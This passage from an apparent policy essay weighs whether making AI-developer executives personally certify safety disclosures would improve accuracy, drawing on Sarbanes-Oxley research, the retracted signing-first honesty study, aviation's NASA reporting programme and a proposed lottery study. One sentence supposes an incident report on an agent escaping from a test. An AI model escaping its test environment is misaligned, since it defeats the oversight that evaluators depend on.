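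Economists test such predictions with an event study. They measure the abnormal return, which is the difference between a company's actual return on the day of the event and the return predicted from how its shares usually move with the market. Bhattacharya and colleagues (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that certification was a "non-event" both for the companies that certified and for those that did not. More than 95% of the companies certified on time. The rest were bankrupt or already in well-known accounting trouble, so investors probably learned little from the signatures. However, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reported positive abnormal returns on average for companies whose executives signed.

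Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at 40 large banking groups. On the day each group certified, its shares returned an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than predicted, which could have been chance. But shares in the other groups had already risen on 31 July, when the first two certified, possibly because investors then expected the rest to follow. The gains on the two days totalled 0.85 to 1 percentage point, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The next 25 largest groups, which were too small to be covered by the SEC's order, showed no significant gain, so a general rise in bank shares probably doesn't explain the result.

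Hirtle thinks banks' share prices reacted because outsiders find banks unusually hard to assess. If so, an oath might be worth even more from an AI developer, whose tests outsiders can barely see. But this support is thin, because the result depends on counting 31 July as a certification day for every bank, and the two banks that signed that day had by far the largest gains. All three studies also measure investors' confidence, not the accuracy of disclosures. The executives were mostly swearing to accounts their companies had already published, and a higher share price cannot show that signing made those accounts more accurate.

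### Profits before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Evidence on accuracy comes from studies of how companies manipulate profits. A manager can change the accounts, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or change the business itself, perhaps by cutting research spending in December to reach the year's profit target.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for both kinds in 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. To detect the paper kind, they measured each company's accruals, the gap between its reported profit and the cash its operations produced. They predicted a normal level from the company's sales growth, its plant and equipment, and the pattern in its industry that year, and treated any difference from that level as a sign of manipulation.

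Paper manipulation rose from 1987, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Manipulation through real business decisions had been declining but rose after the Act, which suggests that managers switched to a method that auditors find harder to question. Similarly, an executive at an AI developer who no longer dared to misreport a biological-weapons test could choose an easier test and report the result accurately.

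Later research casts doubt on the switch from accrual manipulation to real earnings management. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on how researchers designed the analysis. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but that accrual manipulation later returned to its earlier level. Executives signed certificates throughout, so if that finding is right, signing had no lasting effect on accrual manipulation.

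Even the initial fall may have had little to do with signatures. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, and required reports on internal controls. Arthur Andersen was collapsing at the time, and executives saw prosecutors charge their peers. Because all of this reached listed companies at about the same time, there was no similar group that had only the signature or only the other reforms. Cohen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis whether the Act or the publicity caused the decline.

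*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives chose to certify were less likely to inflate their profits. This doesn't show that certifying made their reporting more accurate, because honest executives may be more willing to sign.

A better comparison comes from India, where a 2013 law made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. Before the law, more annual profits than expected fell just above a round number, a sign that managers had nudged them upwards. Afterwards, the excess was no longer statistically significant in annual profits, but quarterly profits showed no improvement. This fits the theory that certification makes accounts more accurate, although annual accounts also get a fuller audit, and the same law changed other things.

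### The cost, and Cunningham's objection

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, testified to Congress in June 2025 that companies corrected their published accounts 1,788 times in 2006, the peak year, and still did so 479 times in 2024, 10% more than in 2023 (Cunningham, 2025, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*). He took this as a sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had not materially reduced errors.

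Counts of corrections are hard to interpret because a rise can mean more mistakes or better detection of old ones. His evidence on early warnings is stronger. Between 2013 and 2022, only 8% to 26% of the control reports that came before a serious correction mentioned an underlying accounting problem. After the correction, the figure was usually 50% to 60%, so companies were mostly documenting weaknesses that were already known.

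In the early years, the control rules cost larger companies an average of $7.3 million and smaller ones $1.5 million. A 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that companies spent an average of $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year complying with the Act. The $1.6 million would be about 0.3% of revenue for a frontier developer just above the $500 million threshold. Such a developer could afford it, but some of the hours would come from the people who run the tests.

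Cunningham mainly criticizes outside audits of internal controls. He argues that companies design controls that auditors can easily check, whether or not those controls prevent errors. He views signatures much more favorably, and wants officers' certificates to mean more than "audit boilerplate". He cites research finding that accounts improved when companies complied with the section that requires signatures, but not when they complied with the section that requires control reports. His testimony therefore supports a short certificate for AI developers and counts against a large system of supporting paperwork. In practice, it is hard to require the certificate without creating the paperwork, because executives who must sign will want documents to rely on.

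### How rarely anyone enforces the certificates

Only a handful of people faced criminal charges for false certification in the Act's first ten years, while the SEC brought more than 200 civil cases under that part of the law (Insurance Journal, 2012). The SEC has since brought such cases less often. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg count fewer than two dozen certification actions against CEOs and CFOs from 2020 to 2024. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone, the SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds.

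Most of those executives ran small companies. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) describe enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent". The SEC usually adds a certification claim to a fraud case it would have brought anyway. In more than 20 years it has apparently brought only one case for a knowingly false certificate alone and none for a careless one, although Steinberg and Steinberg read the rule as covering carelessness.

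Richard Scrushy's acquittal in 2005 is the best-known failure, but it is weaker evidence about certificates than it seems. The certification charge was one of 36 on a 37-page verdict form. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, lawyers said that a conviction for false certification would have followed almost automatically if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud at HealthSouth. The jurors acquitted him on every charge, even though 15 former executives had pleaded guilty, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. The SEC later settled its civil case against him for $81 million, as JURIST's *SEC settles Scrushy accounting fraud case for $81M* (2007) reports.

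One of his subordinates, the former finance chief Weston Smith, did plead guilty to false certification, among other charges, and received 27 months in prison, the trade magazine CFO reported. According to an account from the University of Wollongong, Smith went to the authorities after realising that discovery was near and that the new Act carried heavy penalties. If so, the threat of punishment frightened an insider into talking, but only after years of false accounts. This is one case, and anyone facing prison has several reasons to confess.

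Courts have also made the certificate less useful to investors. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023) describes a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court treated the certificates as statements of opinion. The investors lost because they had not adequately alleged either that the officers disbelieved what they signed or that they had made no meaningful inquiry. The AI certificate outlined earlier would be easier to disprove because it lists the records the signer read.

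Rare enforcement matters because deterrence depends on the chance of punishment as well as its size. If an executive who signed a false certificate had a one in 1,000 chance of serving the 20-year maximum, the average sentence would be about a week. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, Buell (2024) studied three financial scandals since 2008 and found 13 prison sentences from nearly 60 criminal actions. He argues that intent is hard to prove in big organisations, and harder the more senior the defendant, so more indictments would not make each one more likely to succeed. He adds that some theorists think visibly ineffective enforcement is worse than none.

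Steinberg and Steinberg blame the SEC's choices, whereas Buell blames the nature of large companies. Both could be right, and either would be a problem for an AI law that relied on the threat of prison. Even without prosecutions, certificates might improve disclosures if executives asked more questions before signing. But Buell points out that nobody can count the corporate crimes that go undetected, which makes deterrence almost impossible to measure.

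Certificates could even make it easier to escape blame. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that were temporarily exempt from one of the Act's main governance provisions. After an earnings problem, the exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives. At the other companies, compliance seems to have reassured outsiders and protected the chief executives. A signed system card could give the public the same undeserved reassurance, although the provision in the study may not have concerned signatures.

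### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, behavioural science seemed to offer a much easier way to make people honest. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people lied less on a form if they signed a promise of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 miles (10%) more than those who signed last, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Government agencies began moving signature lines to the top of their forms.

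In 2020 all five authors and two colleagues published their failure to replicate the result. Signing first made no difference in five variations with 4,559 participants in total, or in a repeat of one of the original experiments with 1,235. They also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had started with average mileages about 15,000 miles apart, which random assignment should not produce.

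The next year, researchers writing on the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The recorded distances were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles and stopped abruptly there, a pattern no real group of drivers would produce. The journal retracted the original paper in September 2021.

The failure in these experiments removes one reason to expect certificates to work, which is that signing reminds people to be honest. It does not show that certificates are useless, because nobody in the experiments faced prison or had to inspect a test log. If an AI certificate improves anything, it will probably be because the signer fears the consequences or has to look at the evidence.

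### Whether people would say less

Personal exposure could also make disclosures more accurate simply because companies say less. Critics raised this objection to SB 53 soon after Governor Newsom signed it, arguing that any statement about catastrophic risk might later seem materially misleading, so a company is safest avoiding the subject. The incentive to say nothing is strongest in interviews, podcasts and blog posts, because no law requires companies to discuss risk in them. A researcher might once have told an interviewer that a new model worried the biology team, but a lawyer could now advise against giving the interview.

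Personal liability would give employees their own reason to keep quiet, and they gain much less from disclosure than the company does. Employees who had to disclose something anyway would hedge. "The laboratory found no significant help with pathogens" might become "testing did not identify capabilities that the company currently believes would be likely to materially increase risk". The second sentence is harder to prove false because it contains so little information.

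Supporters of the ban reply that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophe, and that large developers can't respond to the ban by publishing nothing because SB 53 requires them to publish certain documents. If the required contents are detailed enough, a penalty for bad-faith falsehoods should do more good than harm. An exemption for people who promptly correct honest mistakes would also make speaking less risky.

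This answers the objection for required documents, provided that the law demands specific facts and not just a "summary", but it doesn't answer it for podcasts and blog posts. A legislature could limit personal penalties to the required documents and hold only the company liable for other statements. Some executives would then lie in interviews at little personal risk, but more researchers would probably keep giving interviews.

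### How aviation gets people to report

People in aviation were also afraid to speak, and regulators responded by protecting those who report. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

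The FAA set up its reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The programme protects pilots from penalties only if the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

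Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent NASA about two million reports. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe. It does not show how many would have reported without protection, and NASA warns that the reports cannot be used to measure how often errors happen.

Even with these protections, airlines must report accidents, and a mechanic who knowingly falsifies a maintenance record can lose their certificate or go to prison. The safe harbour for AI disclosures described earlier would likewise exclude deliberate lies.

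### What would carry over to AI

The aviation model's choice of who receives reports would carry over best, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not enforce the state laws and could take NASA's role. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve. One pilot's mistake is difficult to trace among thousands of flights a day, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a report described the particular route by which an agent had escaped from a test, readers might identify the company at once and the engineer soon afterwards.

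Financial certifications rely on safeguards that AI lacks, such as detailed accounting rules and annual audits. False accounts also tend to come out eventually, because a company cannot pay its bills with cash it does not have. A false claim about a biological-weapons test might never come out if nobody tries to make a weapon. A person who signs an AI company's safety disclosure would therefore have less reason to fear discovery than a finance chief, unless someone outside the company checked the records.

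Certification might work better in AI than in finance, because some AI disclosures are much easier to check than a bank's loan losses, which a chief executive can't recalculate in an afternoon. An assistant can compare the version number in a transparency report with the one in the test log in a few minutes. Certificates are most likely to prevent errors that persist only because nobody checked, such as a mismatched version number.

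### A study of the state laws

The three state laws will not show whether personal exposure makes disclosures more accurate, because they penalise only companies. Comparing reports from before and after California's law came into force in January 2026 would also mix the law's effects with those of better models, public alarm and other new laws. Comparing large developers with small ones, which California does not fine, would mix the law's effect with that of larger safety teams.

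A lottery would avoid most of these problems. New York could run one after its law takes force in January 2027, if the legislature or the Department of Financial Services required certificates:

1. Before a developer starts drafting a transparency report, the department draws lots to decide whether a named executive must certify it and answer personally for a false certificate.
2. After publication, independent checkers choose 20 factual claims from the report at random and compare them with the original test records. They do not know whether anyone certified the report.
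3. The checkers also count how many specific, checkable claims the report contains and how many unfavourable results it discloses.

The last step matters because a report can become more accurate by saying less.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Number of checkable claims | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | Certificates make disclosures more accurate |
| Falls | Falls | Developers are avoiding errors partly by saying less |
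| Stays the same | Falls | Certificates discourage disclosure and improve nothing |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The signature is a formality |

The small number of developers limits what such a study could detect. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong without a certificate and 5% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the checkers would need about 430 independent claims in each group. Claims in the same report are not independent, because a careless team makes several mistakes at once. With 20 claims per report and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (19 × 0.1), or 2.9, to about 1,250 claims, or 63 reports, in each group. Eight developers each publishing eight reports a year would take about two years to produce the 126 reports needed.

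The lottery would probably understate the benefit, because an executive who had to certify half of the company's reports would set up checks that improved the other half too. Assigning whole companies to one group or the other would prevent this, but eight companies are far too few for a reliable comparison. The random inspections might also make developers more careful whether or not anyone signed. To measure that effect, researchers would need to check reports published before the study began, but the state laws do not generally require developers to keep the test logs used for those reports.
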